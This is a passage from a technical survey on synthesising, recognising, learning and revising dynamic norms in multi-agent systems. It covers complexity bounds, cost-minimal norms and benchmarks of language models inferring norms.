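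A machine that counts shows how much memory a norm can need. Suppose it counts in binary from 0 to 2ⁿ − 1 on *n* cells and then accepts. The machine never has a choice of moves, and only one symbol is correct at each step, so a norm that meets the objective leaves a single path, which runs for at least 2ⁿ steps before the machine accepts. If the same pair of environment state and normative state occurred twice before then, the path would loop and the machine would never accept. The product of system and norm must therefore have at least 2ⁿ such pairs. With *n* = 40 and a million environment states, the norm needs at least about 1.1 million normative states. Each extra cell doubles 2ⁿ but adds comparatively few environment states, so the number of normative states needed grows exponentially with *n*.

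### An extra agent that issues the prohibitions

CTL can describe what may or must happen, but not what a particular group of agents can bring about. Alechina and colleagues therefore use ATL\*, a more expressive version of ATL. Its formula ⟨⟨*A*⟩⟩*ψ* means that the agents in group *A* have strategies that make *ψ* true whatever the other agents do. They single out two kinds of objective:

- A *strategic permission*, such as ⟨⟨*A*⟩⟩*ψ*, requires that a group be able to do something. For example, an ambulance must be able to park in its own place at the hospital whenever it is ready. A norm can ensure this by forbidding everybody else to park there.
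- A *strategic prohibition*, such as ¬⟨⟨*A*⟩⟩*ψ*, requires that a group be unable to do something. For example, a group of juvenile delinquents must not be able to hold a road race. A norm can forbid them to drive fast without slowing down the ambulances.

Their method turns the search for a norm into the search for a strategy:

1. Add an agent, called agent 0, whose moves are sets of prohibitions such as {(ask, agent 2)}. With two ordinary agents and two actions there are four possible prohibitions, so agent 0 has 2⁴ = 16 moves, including the empty set.
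2. Write the set that agent 0 picks into the next state, and take those actions away from the ordinary agents there.
3. Work out whether agent 0 has a strategy under which the objective is true.
4. Turn that strategy into a norm. The strategy is a Mealy machine, as a norm is, and its internal states become part of the norm's memory.

Step 3 cannot use ATL\* directly, because an ATL\* formula about what a group can do leaves everyone outside the group free to do anything, so agent 0 could drop its prohibitions. Alechina and colleagues therefore translate the objective into ATL with *strategy contexts*. In this logic, as Laroussinie, Markey and Sangnier (2015) explain in *ATLsc with partial observation*, when some agents adopt new strategies, the others keep the ones they already have, so the norm stays in force.

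A static norm corresponds to a strategy without memory, which chooses its prohibitions from the current environment state alone. The enlarged system's state also contains the last set of prohibitions, which such a strategy cannot use. If it could, it could run a traffic light without any other memory, by stopping whichever vehicle it did not stop last time.

In the construction as printed, a prohibition applies one step after agent 0 picks it, whereas a norm's prohibitions apply at once. The delay matters in the example where any work must be followed by two moments of rest. Agent 0 must decide whether to forbid requests at the next step before it can tell whether somebody is making one now. To be safe, it must forbid them after every step at which one was possible, even if nobody asked. Splitting each step in two, so that agent 0 moves first and the other agents respond, removes the delay.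 This doubles the length of the paths but doesn't change the bounds on synthesis.

### Ensuring an ability and preventing one

Each switch in the question between "there is a strategy" and "for all strategies" adds a level of exponentiation to the method's running time.

For a strategic permission, the problem is to decide whether there are a norm and strategies for the group that succeed against everything the others may do. This involves one switch between "there is" and "for all", and the problem is in 2-EXPTIME, meaning it can be solved in time 2^(2^p(*n*)) for some polynomial p. For a strategic prohibition, the problem is to decide whether there is a norm under which, for all strategies of the group, there is something the others can do to make the group fail. The second switch puts this problem in 3-EXPTIME. If the group contains every agent, there are no others to respond, and the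 bound drops to 2-EXPTIME.

| Norm | Objective | Difficulty of synthesis |
|---|---|---|
| static | CTL formula | NP-complete |
| dynamic | CTL formula | EXPTIME-complete |
| dynamic | a group can do something | in 2-EXPTIME |
| dynamic | a group cannot do something | in 3-EXPTIME |
| dynamic | all agents together cannot do something | in 2-EXPTIME |

These functions grow extremely fast. Starting from *n* = 3, one exponential gives 2³ = 8, two give 2⁸ = 256 and three give 2²⁵⁶, or about 10⁷⁷. The last three rows are only upper limits. Alechina and colleagues conjecture that their general bound is tight but leave the proof to future work.

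Much of the difficulty comes from the objective rather than the norm. *The Impact of Strategies and Information in Model Checking for Multi-Agent Systems* (2023) lists the complexity of checking an ATL\* objective on a given system. Even with no norm to find, this is 2EXPTIME-complete if the agents' strategies can use memory. Finding a norm that gives a group an ability is therefore in the same complexity class as checking whether the group has that ability.

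If the agents' strategies have no memory, checking is only PSPACE-complete. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with polynomial storage, which takes at most exponential time. Laroussinie and colleagues show that the logic with strategy contexts is also PSPACE-complete if no strategy has memory. In the method above, this case corresponds to a static norm for agents that also don't use memory.

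The bounds for dynamic norms also assume that the norm and the agents have access to the complete environment state. If agents with memory see only part of it, checking an ATL\* objective is undecidable, so no algorithm gives the right answer in every case. Laroussinie and colleagues prove that the problem is decidable if all the agents see the same part.

### What a designer can conclude from the bounds

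A worst-case bound shows that no method will be fast for every system and objective, but a designer can't use it to predict how long their own problem will take or how much memory their norm will need.

For CTL objectives, the difficulty of finding a norm depends much more on the length of the formula than on the size of the system. *On the Complexity of ATL and ATL\* Module Checking* (Bozzelli and Murano, 2017) discusses *module checking*, the problem of deciding whether a formula remains true however the system is pruned. For CTL this is also EXPTIME-complete, but if the formula's size is fixed, the time grows only polynomially with the size of the system. The same holds for norm synthesis, because a norm that achieves *φ* exists exactly when ¬*φ* does not survive every pruning.

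But the length of an objective can grow with the number of agents. With one producer and *m* consumers, *φ*₂ has 4*m* − 1 operators, so it has 7 for two consumers and 39 for ten.

The bound for CTL depends on the number of states in the system, which may be enormous. Ten robots on a grid of 100 by 100 squares have about 10⁴⁰ combinations of positions, so even a polynomial-time method is useless without a simpler model, such as one that covers a single junction. Agent 0 also has many possible moves, since ten agents with five actions each give 50 possible prohibitions and therefore 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, sets of prohibitions.

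The designer can also fix the number of normative states in advance and increase it only if the search fails. With the number fixed, a dynamic norm is again a table of polynomial size that a computer can guess and check, so the problem is back in NP for CTL objectives.

This works well in the market. With one normative state there are only three norms, and all of them fail *φ*₂. With two, a norm has three options in each normative state when both consumers are waiting, which gives 3² = 9 combinations. For each of the eight pairs of normative state and environment state, the update can lead to either normative state, which gives 2⁸ = 256 possibilities. That makes 9 × 256 = 2,304 norms to test, including the turn-taking norm. With three normative states there would be more than 14 million.

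*Alternating-time temporal logic with finite-memory strategies* (2013) reports a similar effect for agents' strategies. If their memory size is fixed in advance, checking ATL\* objectives takes polynomial space, even when agents see only part of the state.

The weakness of this approach is that, when no norm works, it would have to search every size up to the exponential limit before it could report failure. The automaton method detects that case directly, because the combined automaton accepts no tree.

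### A cap on the cost of each step

A norm that meets the objective may still be too expensive. *Synthesising Minimum Cost Dynamic Norms* gives each prohibition a cost, which can stand for what the agent loses or for what the operator spends on enforcement, such as the price of ticket barriers. The cost may differ between agents. For example, a smoking ban costs a non-smoker nothing. At the crossing, it might cost 100 to stop vehicle 1, an ambulance, but 1 to stop vehicle 2. The designer also chooses how to combine the costs of simultaneous prohibitions, for instance by adding them or counting only the highest.

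The paper uses two measures of a norm's cost. The *single-step cost* is the highest cost the norm can impose at any one step, and the *average cost* is the long-run average over all steps. A short lockdown during a pandemic has a high single-step cost but a low average cost.

Capping the cost of a single step does not make synthesis harder. If no step may cost more than *m*, the designer removes every set of prohibitions that costs more than *m* from agent 0's moves. The rest of the method and the bounds stay the same.

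A computer can find the lowest cap that works by repeatedly halving the range of possible caps, provided that a larger set of prohibitions never costs less than a smaller one. In the crossing example, if a set's cost is the sum of its prohibitions' costs, the highest cost is 101, so seven rounds are enough.

The lowest cap depends on the objective. If only the ambulance must be able to travel back and forth safely, the lowest cap is 1, and a norm can meet it by never letting vehicle 2 go. The traffic light achieves the same objective but has a cost of 100 at every other step. If vehicle 2 must also have a safe plan, the norm has to stop the ambulance at some steps, and the lowest cap rises to 100. The norm that never lets vehicle 2 go also shows a limitation of this measure: its value is the same whether a prohibition applies once or forever.

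*On Angels and Demons* (Catta, Galimullin and Mittelmann, 2026) also caps the cost of each step, but its prohibitions are permanent. A player called the demon removes transitions from a system while another player, the traveller, moves through it. In one example, a security engineer keeps a user out of a computer's administrative module by removing the two transitions that lead into it, in an order that depends on where the user is.

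Checking what the demon can achieve is PSPACE-complete, so permanent prohibitions may be easier to handle than dynamic norms. However, permanent prohibitions can't make the producer alternate between its two consumers. A finite system has finitely many transitions, so the demon must eventually stop removing them. From then on the prohibitions are static and cannot guarantee service to both consumers.

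### An average cost without a minimum

There may be no norm that minimises the average cost. *Synthesising Minimum Cost Dynamic Norms* proves this with a two-state system, where *p* is false in one state and true in the other. When *p* is true, the system always returns to the state where *p* is false. When *p* is false, an agent can advance, which makes *p* true at the next step, or stay. The objective is that *p* be true infinitely often.

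The norm has to forbid staying from time to time, and each such prohibition costs 1. A static norm must forbid staying whenever *p* is false, since otherwise the agent could stay there forever. The system then alternates between its two states and the costs run 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, so the lowest average cost a static norm can achieve is 1/2.

The paper's dynamic norms have a lower average cost. A norm with *n* normative states can cycle through them in a fixed order and, in only one of them, forbid the agent from staying where it is. When the norm reaches that state, either *p* is already true or the agent has to advance, which makes *p* true at the next step. So *p* is true at least about once per cycle, and the average cost is 1/*n*, which is 0.1 with ten normative states and 0.01 with a hundred.

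A norm that also depends on the environment state can do slightly better. Such a norm can count the steps since *p* was last true, forbid staying at the *n*th step, and restart the count once *p* has been true. If the agent stays whenever it can, each round has *n* steps where *p* is false and one where it is true, so the average cost is 1/(*n* + 1). With *n* = 1, this is the static norm, which has an average cost of 1/2.

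No norm with *n* normative states can cost less than that. Suppose the agent stays whenever the norm allows it. While it stays, the environment state does not change, so each normative state depends only on the one before. If *n* steps pass without a prohibition, the next normative state must be one that has already occurred. The same sequence then repeats forever, so the norm never forbids staying again and *p* is never true again. A norm that meets the objective must therefore forbid staying at least once in every *n* + 1 steps.

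The designer can therefore bring the cost as close to zero as they like, but no finite norm has zero cost. For any norm that works, another with one more normative state has a lower cost.

| Norm | Normative states | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| forbid staying at every step | 1 | 1 |
| forbid staying whenever *p* is false | 1 | 1/2 |
| fixed cycle | *n* | 1/*n* |
| count the steps since *p* was true | *n* | 1/(*n* + 1) |
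| ever longer gaps between prohibitions | infinitely many | 0 |

Infinite memory would let the average tend to zero, as the last row shows. Suppose the norm forbids staying after one step, then after two more, then after three more, and so on. In the first million steps it forbids staying only about 1,400 times, an average of 0.0014 per step. *p* is still true infinitely often, but there is no limit on how long the agent can keep it false.

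Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jurdziński (2005), in *Mean-Payoff Parity Games*, had already found this effect in games where a player wants a high average reward but also has to meet a condition infinitely often. In their example, the player gets a reward of 10 at each step on one loop but must keep returning to a state where the reward is only 2. Without memory, the best average is 6. If the player goes round the loop nine times between visits to that state, the average is 9.6, and more rounds bring it closer to 10. To get exactly 10, the player has to make the visits ever rarer, which takes infinite memory.

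*Measuring Permissiveness in Parity Games* (Bouyer, Markey and colleagues, 2011) applies such games to *multi-strategies*, which are very close to norms. A multi-strategy lets a player choose among several moves and incurs a penalty for each move it blocks. The paper proves that a multi-strategy with the lowest possible average penalty always exists if the player can win at all, but it allows infinite memory. The two-state example therefore has no minimum because norms are required to be finite.

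### Norms within epsilon of the optimum

A designer can still ask for a norm whose average cost is nearly as low as possible. A norm is *ε-optimal* if its average cost is at most *ε* higher than that of any other norm that achieves the objective. In the two-state example, such norms can have average costs arbitrarily close to zero, so a norm is ε-optimal if its average cost is at most *ε*. The counting norm needs nine normative states for *ε* = 0.1 and 99 for *ε* = 0.01.

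*Synthesising Minimum Cost Dynamic Norms* proves that an ε-optimal norm exists for every *ε* greater than zero if some norm achieves the objective and the objective has the form "group *A* can ensure *ψ*", where *ψ* contains no further claims about abilities. The proof combines the game that includes agent 0 with an automaton that checks whether *ψ* is true of a run. The automaton gives each state a number, and *ψ* is true of a run exactly when the lowest number that occurs infinitely often is even.

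The result is a game of the kind Chatterjee and colleagues studied, in which agent 0 and the group act as a single player. With finite memory, that player can get within *ε* of the best average by acting only to optimize the average for a long time, then doing what the objective requires, and then starting again. The norm is agent 0's part of this strategy.

Setting a budget may be more practical than looking for the lowest average. In the two-state example, suppose each step adds 1 to the budget and each prohibition subtracts 100. A norm that never lets the budget fall below zero can then forbid staying at most once in a hundred steps in the long run, and 99 normative states are enough if the budget starts slightly above zero.

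Chatterjee and Doyen (2010) prove in *Energy Parity Games* that if a player can win a game with this kind of budget, finite memory is enough to do so. The player needs at most 2(*N* − 1)*W* + 1 memory states, where *N* is the number of states in the game and *W* is the largest amount that one step can add to or take from the budget. Some games require that many. For ten states and amounts of up to 100, the maximum is 1,801 memory states.

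The designer could also add a deadline to the objective. Without one, the average cost in the two-state example has no minimum, because a norm can always delay the next prohibition a little longer. If *p* had to be true at least once in every ten steps, the lowest average cost would be 1/10, and the counting norm would achieve it with nine normative states.

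## How can a newcomer tell which norms are in force?

A norm can coordinate only agents that know what it forbids. Huang and colleagues assume that the agents already in a system know its norm, but they also want new agents to join while the system is running. A newcomer sees at least part of the environment but may not see the normative state.

Under a static norm, an agent that sees the whole environment state can conclude that any action it observes is always legal in that state. For example, if a producer serves consumer 1 while both consumers are waiting, the newcomer learns that serving consumer 1 is legal whenever both are waiting. If the norm has memory, the same observation shows only that the action was legal this time, and the norm may forbid it in the next round. The newcomer therefore has to work out both the rule and the current normative state.

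Huang and colleagues call this task *norm recognition*. They assume that the newcomer knows a finite set Ψ of candidate normative systems, one of which is in force. Their reason is that designers usually build an agent for a particular kind of setting. The set can still be large, since even the market with two consumers has 2,304 possible norms with two normative states.

### Guaranteed and possible recognition

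Let *N*₀ be the norm in force and *x* the newcomer. The function *Oₓ* assigns to each environment state what the newcomer sees there, so *Oₓ*(*ρ*) is the sequence of observations along a path *ρ*. Other paths may produce the same sequence, some of them under other candidates. A path *identifies* *N*₀ if every path with the same observations, under any candidate in Ψ, is a path under *N*₀. Huang and colleagues then define two problems:

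- *Guaranteed recognition* (NC₁): is there a number *k* such that every path under *N*₀ of length *k* or more identifies *N*₀?
- *Possible recognition* (NC₂): is there at least one finite path under *N*₀ that identifies *N*₀?

If recognition is guaranteed, the newcomer will know the norm after *k* steps, no matter how the newcomer behaves. If recognition is only possible, some course of events would reveal the norm, but those events may never happen. The newcomer needs to identify the norm only once, because later observations cannot make a ruled-out candidate possible again.

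Huang and colleagues describe possible recognition as the newcomer finding out which norms are in force by moving in a smart way. Their definition is weaker, because a path also includes the choices of the other agents and the environment. Suppose two candidate normative systems differ only in what they forbid after a cyber-attack. Recognition is possible if an attack can happen, even if the newcomer cannot cause one.

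### Turn-taking or a queue?

In the example, a new consumer joins the market and has to find out whether the producer takes turns or keeps a queue. Suppose there are two other consumers and the newcomer is consumer 3. The producer makes one item per round, and every consumer always wants one. While the newcomer has a request outstanding, it can see who else is waiting for the same producer. When another consumer's request disappears, the newcomer knows that consumer got an item. Without a request of its own, it can't see the other consumers' requests.

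All three consumers ask at the start. The table gives the order in which the producer then serves them.

| Norm | The newcomer only waits | The newcomer cancels once, in round 1 |
|---|---|---|
| turn-taking | 1, 2, 3, 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3, 1, 2, 3 |
| queue | 1, 2, 3, 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 1, 3, 2, 1 |
| turn moves on by two | 1, 3, 2, 1, 3, 2 | 1, 3, 2, 1, 3, 2 |

A newcomer that only waits cannot distinguish turn-taking from a queue. Each consumer goes to the back of the queue after getting an item, so the order is always the same under both norms.

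Huang and colleagues then let the newcomer cancel its request during a serving step and ask again in the next round. Under turn-taking, the newcomer's turn still comes in round 3. In the queue, it loses its place, and consumer 1, which asks again at the same moment, gets the third item because it has the lower number. They recommend cancelling at least twice, which works even if the queue breaks ties in the newcomer's favour.

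Recognition is now possible but not guaranteed, because the newcomer may never cancel. To guarantee it, the paper changes the norm rather than the newcomer's abilities. If the turn moves by two consumers each round, the second item goes to consumer 3, whereas the queue gives it to consumer 2. The newcomer can then tell the norms apart by round 2 just by waiting.

This guarantee holds only if the newcomer cannot cancel, a limit the paper doesn't discuss. A newcomer that cancelled in every round would never have a request outstanding just after the producer served someone, so it would never see who got the item.

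The new turn order can also defeat the purpose of the norm, because with an even number of consumers it never reaches half of them. With four consumers, for example, the turn goes 1, 3, 1, 3. A designer who changes a norm to make it easier to recognise therefore has to check that it still meets its objective.

Finally, the definitions assume that the newcomer watches from the first step. Suppose it arrives just after consumer 1 has got an item. Under a queue norm, consumer 2 is at the front, and consumer 1 and the newcomer join behind, so the producer serves 2, 1, 3 repeatedly. A norm that moves the turn on by two each time gives the same order if it starts at consumer 2. A newcomer that doesn't know whose turn it was on arrival cannot tell the two norms apart by waiting.

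### Following one rival or all of them

A computer can decide in polynomial time whether recognition is guaranteed. It looks for a counterexample, an endless path under *N*₀ that the newcomer cannot distinguish from an endless path under another candidate. To find one, Huang and colleagues run *N*₀ and the other candidate in parallel, pairing a state of the environment and norm under *N*₀ with such a state under the other candidate. A pair can move on only if both states move and the newcomer's observations still match.

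The number of pairs is at most the product of the two systems' sizes. Since this is finite, any endless path has to repeat a pair, so the computer only has to look for a loop reachable from the start. For turn-taking and the queue, it finds one after three rounds, when all three consumers are waiting, the turn is back at 1 and the queue is again 1–2–3.

A single rival shows that recognition isn't guaranteed, but to show that recognition is possible, the computer has to find a single path that rules out every rival. It follows one path under *N*₀ and keeps track of every state, under any candidate, that fits what the newcomer has seen. After each step, it replaces these states with their successors and drops those that don't match the new observation. If only states of *N*₀ remain, the path identifies *N*₀.

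With *n* states there are 2ⁿ possible sets of states, but the computer needs to store only the current one, which takes *n* bits. For a million states that is 125 kilobytes, although the number of possible sets has about 300,000 digits. The problem is therefore in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with polynomial storage.

It is also PSPACE-complete. Huang and colleagues prove this by translating another PSPACE-complete problem into this one, that of deciding whether a nondeterministic automaton can produce every possible sequence of letters. One part of their system can produce any sequence, and the other only those the automaton can produce. The norm *N*₀ forces the system into the unrestricted part at the first step, while the rival norm *N*₁ forces it into the other. The newcomer sees only the letters. If the automaton can produce every sequence, whatever the newcomer sees under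 *N*₀ could also have happened under *N*₁. If it cannot produce some sequence, seeing that sequence identifies *N*₀.

Both norms are static. Each forbids one action in the starting state and nothing afterwards, so neither requires memory. The difficulty comes from partial observation, because the newcomer cannot see which part of the system it is in or which state the automaton has reached.

(In the printed proof, the newcomer itself takes the first step. It would know the norm immediately if it remembered which action it had taken, but the definitions compare only what it sees. The proof still works if another agent takes that step out of the newcomer's sight.)

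The problem is much easier if the newcomer sees the whole environment state and there are only two candidate norms, even if both have memory. Each norm updates its memory by a function of the environment state, so the newcomer can calculate each candidate's normative state. An algorithm then has only one combination of states to follow along each path, and can decide in polynomial time whether recognition is possible.

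Control theorists have found a similar gap for *detectability*, which concerns whether an observer can work out a machine's current state from its outputs. Balun and Masopust (2019), in *On Verification of D-Detectability for Discrete Event Systems*, study a version where the observer must distinguish only certain pairs of states. Deciding whether the observer can eventually do this on every run takes polynomial time, but deciding whether there is at least one run on which the observer can eventually do so is PSPACE-complete. According to *Complexity of Deciding Detectability in Discrete Event Systems* (2017), the one-run question remains PSPACE-complete for ordinary detectability even in very simple systems.

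### Early methods for inferring norms

These results assume a newcomer that reasons perfectly about a known list of candidate norms. Researchers have also built agents that infer norms from behaviour. In *Internal agent architecture for norm identification*, Savarimuthu, Cranefield and colleagues described an agent that infers the norm for using a park. Many early methods mined records of behaviour for patterns, often looking for what came before a sanction. Cranefield, Meneguzzi and colleagues point out that learning from sanctions is difficult where agents mostly comply.

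In *Norm Identification through Plan Recognition*, Oren and Meneguzzi (2020) describe an agent that infers norms from compliant behaviour. Suppose the agent watches people travel from Aberdeen to Paris. It works out their goal, generates the other routes they could have taken, and lists the places on those routes that they avoided. If travellers keep avoiding London, the agent infers a possible prohibition on passing through it, but drops that hypothesis as soon as someone travels through London. The basic method works only if nobody breaks the norms, so the paper adds an extension that tolerates violations. The method can learn only norms that attach a prohibition or obligation to a task, and such norms cannot express turn-taking.

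Cranefield and colleagues turned to Bayesian inference, which updates the probability of each candidate norm after every observation. According to *Mining International Political Norms from the GDELT Database* (2020), most of this early work used simulated societies.

### Learning five norms out of 68

A more recent Bayesian experiment includes some norms with memory. In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction in Markov Games*, Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024) put a learner among three experienced agents that pick apples and clean a river. The experienced agents follow five norms, and the learner considers 68 possible norms. The learner sees the whole environment and every action.

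The learner assumes that the others pursue their own interests within a shared set of norms. For example, cleaning the river takes effort, so seeing an agent clean when it could be picking apples is evidence of a duty to clean. The 68 candidate norms can combine in 2⁶⁸ (about 3 × 10²⁰) ways, so the learner updates its belief in each norm separately, as if no other norm existed.

The learner learned most of the five norms within 300 steps. The exception was the farmer's obligation to pay the cleaner, which it gave a probability of only about 0.4. Farmers had to run after the cleaner to pay and often did not manage it in time, so the learner tended to conclude that the obligation did not exist.

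The learner also accepted many norms that nobody was following. When it accepted norms with a probability of at least 95%, it found 83% of the active norms on average, but only 32% of the norms it accepted were active, or roughly four out of thirteen. Some of the extra norms overlapped with real ones. Others described regularities of the environment, such as a ban on moving when the river is more than 55% dirty. Nobody moved in such conditions because the cleaners never let the river get that dirty, so observation alone could not show whether the ban existed.

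The candidates include obligations with deadlines, which need memory, but not turn-taking or open-ended counting.

### Language models as newcomers

*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can learn an unfamiliar norm. A model controls a newcomer on a grid that represents a café, with at least five other agents. One of 50 arbitrary norms is in force, and when an agent breaks it, a red cross marks that agent for one step. The newcomer has 200 steps to learn the norm, during which at least one other agent ignores it. The model sees every agent's position, the last ten steps and a few earlier sanctions, and writes down what it thinks the norm is.

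The model then uses its final guess to complete new tasks. In each task the shortest route breaks the norm, and the model succeeds only if it finishes without ever breaking it. The table gives success rates in the café. The human figures are the best result for each of 25 norms, not an average.

| What the norm concerns | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | Best human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
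| access to places | 69.4% | 69.4% | 100% | 100% |
| how or when an agent moves | 48.5% | 45.5% | 84.8% | 100% |
| the shape of a queue | 66.7% | 20.8% | 91.7% | 88% |
| sharing seats, doors and areas | 30.3% | 48.5% | 84.8% | 67% |
| all norms | 55.3% | 44.0% | 90.7% | 88% |

GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded about twice as often when told the norm, so its main difficulty was identifying the norm. Both models did nearly as well in new places as in familiar ones.

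Four of the eleven norms about how or when an agent moves require memory of earlier steps. Three of these set a rhythm, such as never moving on two steps in a row, and the fourth forbids sitting down before visiting a marked zone. Five others depend on the step number, which the models could read, so they are static if the clock counts as part of the state. The remaining two prescribe a direction of travel. The group's success rates combine all eleven norms, so they don't show whether memory makes a norm harder to learn. Even when told the norm, GPT-5.6 Sol did worse on this group than on norms about access to places, so some of the difference comes from difficulty following the norm rather than discovering it.

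The models' guesses improved most after they had broken the norm themselves, less after another agent had, and hardly at all after they observed compliant behaviour. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol guessed that agents must not move within six squares of a member of another group. It saw others make 173 such moves without being sanctioned, but revised its guess only when it was sanctioned itself. Most of the human participants reported relying on watching others at least as much as on their own violations. The models' difficulty learning from others' behaviour would matter even more in the market of Huang and colleagues, where nobody can break the norm and a newcomer can observe only compliant behaviour.

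Li and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, on some norms and tested it on different norms of the same type. Its success rate rose from zero to at most 13.7%, but it still learned almost nothing from watching others.

A newcomer can also mistake a habit for a norm. *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) describes a small language model that answers exam questions and can improve its answers by debating with two others. The others respond only if its message follows a hidden norm, such as including a star symbol. Otherwise, it receives "No response" without an explanation. Each of the 48 norms applies to a single message, so the model doesn't need to remember earlier messages to follow it.

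A newcomer that could only look back at the last ten debates largely failed to follow the norms. It did better when a separate component, often a stronger model, inferred the norm and edited its messages. But when the other agents also had personal habits that nobody enforced, the component copied those too. In one case, it described the norm as the required symbol plus three irrelevant habits. The copying continued when Wynn and colleagues limited messages to 200 words and gave the other agents long-winded habits, such as opening with a sonnet. Under these conditions, accuracy and norm-following both fell by more than half with Gemma 4 31B, the best model they tried in this component.

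*NormGym* reports better results on this point. Li and colleagues took eight norms that GPT-5.6 Sol had followed perfectly and gave all the other agents an irrelevant habit. The model still succeeded every time on six of the eight and never mistook the habit for the norm. This test was easier, though, because it used only norms the model had already mastered.

### Rules with memory and the missing experiment

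An agent can also learn a rule with memory directly as an automaton. In *Learning specifications for reactive synthesis with safety constraints* (2026), a robot has to visit a shipwreck and a school of fish in either order, preferably the shipwreck first, and stay off coral reefs. The rule needs memory because the robot's position doesn't show which places it has visited. From 1,000 demonstrations, the learning algorithm recovered an automaton with the correct structure and with probabilities within 0.02 of the true ones. The rule describes one robot's task rather than a norm for a group, but a dynamic norm has the same kind of finite memory.

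Observing more behaviour doesn't help a newcomer choose between two candidate norms if that behaviour never reveals the difference between them. Murjani and Patel (2026), in *Exact Distinguishability in Non-Markovian Decision Processes*, prove this for models whose memory is a finite automaton. In their example, one model stores whether an initial signal pointed left or right, and the other has no memory. An agent can wait, which produces a random signal under both models, or run down a corridor, which reveals the stored signal only if there is one. If the agent always waits, the odds between the two models never change, even though the first model's memory takes both values.

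Their algorithm checks whether data from a given way of behaving can ever distinguish two candidate models. Like the test for guaranteed recognition, it runs both in parallel. Each model's memory is a function of what the agent has done and seen, so each history leads to only one pair of states, and the running time grows linearly with the number of pairs. If the models differ within reach, the algorithm outputs the action that would reveal the difference. In the market, that action is cancelling a request and asking again.

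Murjani and Patel also give the example of a freight planner who avoids a route for one period after every late delivery. The planner can never learn from past records, however many years they cover, whether delays on that route last into the next period. Sending a single shipment on the route straight after a late one would begin to test this.

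## What if the rules must change in ways nobody foresaw?

A newcomer that has identified the norm in force can stop looking until somebody changes it. Parliaments amend traffic laws, and a market's administrator may replace turn-taking with a queue. After such a change, even the agents that have been there longest have to find out what is legal.

### Two meanings of "dynamic"

A dynamic norm moves between normative states that its designer provided. *Norm revision* adds, removes or replaces norms while the system is running. Broersen, Gabbay and van der Torre (2012), in *Discussion paper*, draw a similar distinction between first-order changes in obligations and second-order changes in norms. When the turn passes from consumer 1 to consumer 2, the producer's obligation changes but the norm stays the same. Replacing turn-taking with a queue changes the norm too. They illustrate this second-order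 change with automata that change other automata.

Huang and colleagues motivate dynamic norms with the example of war and peace, which fits either meaning. Suppose a port lets ships enter at any hour in peacetime but only in daylight in wartime. The designer writes both rules beforehand and gives the norm two normative states. A declaration of war then moves the norm from one state to the other without anyone having to revise the rules.

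Suppose war comes in a form nobody imagined. No one declares it, and the attackers falsify the satellite signals that ships use to navigate. The update function *δ*ᵤ gives a next normative state for every environment state in the model, but none of those states describes false signals. The norm therefore stays in its peacetime state, and ships keep entering at night. Even if somebody switched it to its wartime state by hand, the daylight rule might not help, because the designer wrote it for a different danger.

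If a designer can list every norm that might be needed and the event that should bring each into force, a single dynamic norm can contain them all. For example, a market could serve consumers in turn during peacetime and always serve the hospital first in wartime. This takes three normative states if turn-taking restarts from consumer 1 after the war. Revision is needed when a norm or event is missing from the list. Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz (2018) argue in *Reasoning about Norms Revision* that designers often cannot anticipate every state a system may reach. The system's objectives also change as people add goals and drop old ones.

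### Adding and removing norms

The simplest revision is to add a norm. Alechina and colleagues write *G* ⊕ *N* for the system *G* with the norm *N* added, and *G* ⊖ *N* for the system without it. Huang and colleagues object that an earlier formal language for such updates describes the change but not whether the new set of norms ensures that the system meets its objectives.

Adding a norm can make a previously true objective false. In the market, the objective *φ*₁ ("service always possible") is true without any norms, but becomes false if the administrator adds a norm against serving consumer 1. Objectives about all paths, such as AG ¬crash, once true, stay true when norms are added, because a new norm only removes paths.

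A new norm can break an earlier objective about what a group can do, either by removing an ability the group should have or by creating one it should not have. If the city bans everyone from driving faster than 20 miles per hour, its ambulances lose an ability they are supposed to have. Suppose, instead, that a street is free of road races only because police cars can always block it. A norm that bars police cars from the street then makes a race possible. Alechina and colleagues recommend joining the old objectives to the new one with "and" whenever a computer looks for an additional norm. Somebody then has to keep a record of the old objectives, and the formula gets longer with every revision.

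In *norm removal*, a computer looks for existing norms to drop so that a new objective becomes true. With *k* norms, the algorithm checks the objective for each of the 2ᵏ sets it could drop, which is 1,024 sets for ten norms and about a billion for thirty. Alechina and colleagues prove that norm removal is 2EXPTIME-complete in the length of the objective, just like checking a single ATL\* objective. Norm removal takes exponential time in the number of norms.

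Removing a norm, however, removes it for everyone. To exempt ambulances from the speed limit, the city has to drop the limit and then add a new one that doesn't apply to them.

### Duties that are already running

A norm may change while an agent is complying with it. Suppose a farmer has 30 steps to pay the cleaner, starting at step 100. At step 120 the administrator shortens the period to ten steps. If the change applies to this payment, the farmer is already ten steps late without having broken any rule.

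Tinnemeier, Dastani and Meyer (2010) therefore distinguish a norm from its *instances*, the particular duties and prohibitions that arise when the norm's condition becomes true. The farmer's debt from step 100 is an instance of the norm about paying cleaners. Tinnemeier and colleagues present rule-based programming constructs for changing norms or instances while the system runs, and a mechanism that automatically updates instances when their norm changes.

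Whether an update should reach existing instances is both a legal and a technical question. *When do rule changes count-as legal rule changes?* (2016) notes that a rule change's effects, such as retroactively making people criminals, can bear on whether the change is itself legal. Checking this means working out the effects before making the change. The administrator could instead let existing instances run out under the old norm, but then two neighbouring farmers may have different deadlines, and each has to know which version applies.

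### Looser, stricter or just different

Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz classify revisions by comparing the paths that violate the old norms with those that violate the new ones. A *relaxation* leaves only some of the old violations, and a *strengthening* keeps them all and adds others. Any other revision is an *alteration*.

In one of their examples, cars on a 10-kilometre road may not exceed 15 km/h, and the fine is €10,000. The objective is that no car stays on the road for more than 35 minutes. At 15 km/h the trip takes 40 minutes, so every driver who obeys the norm defeats the objective. The paper proposes three relaxations, whose effects are easy to calculate:

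| Rule | Shortest legal trip | Can a car comply and finish in 35 minutes? |
|---|---|---|
| at most 15 km/h (the original) | 40 minutes | no |
| at most 15 km/h in heavy traffic | 40 minutes in heavy traffic | only if traffic is light for long enough |
| at most 20 km/h | 30 minutes | yes |
| at most 15 km/h in the first half | 20 minutes plus the second half | yes, at 20 km/h or more in the second half |

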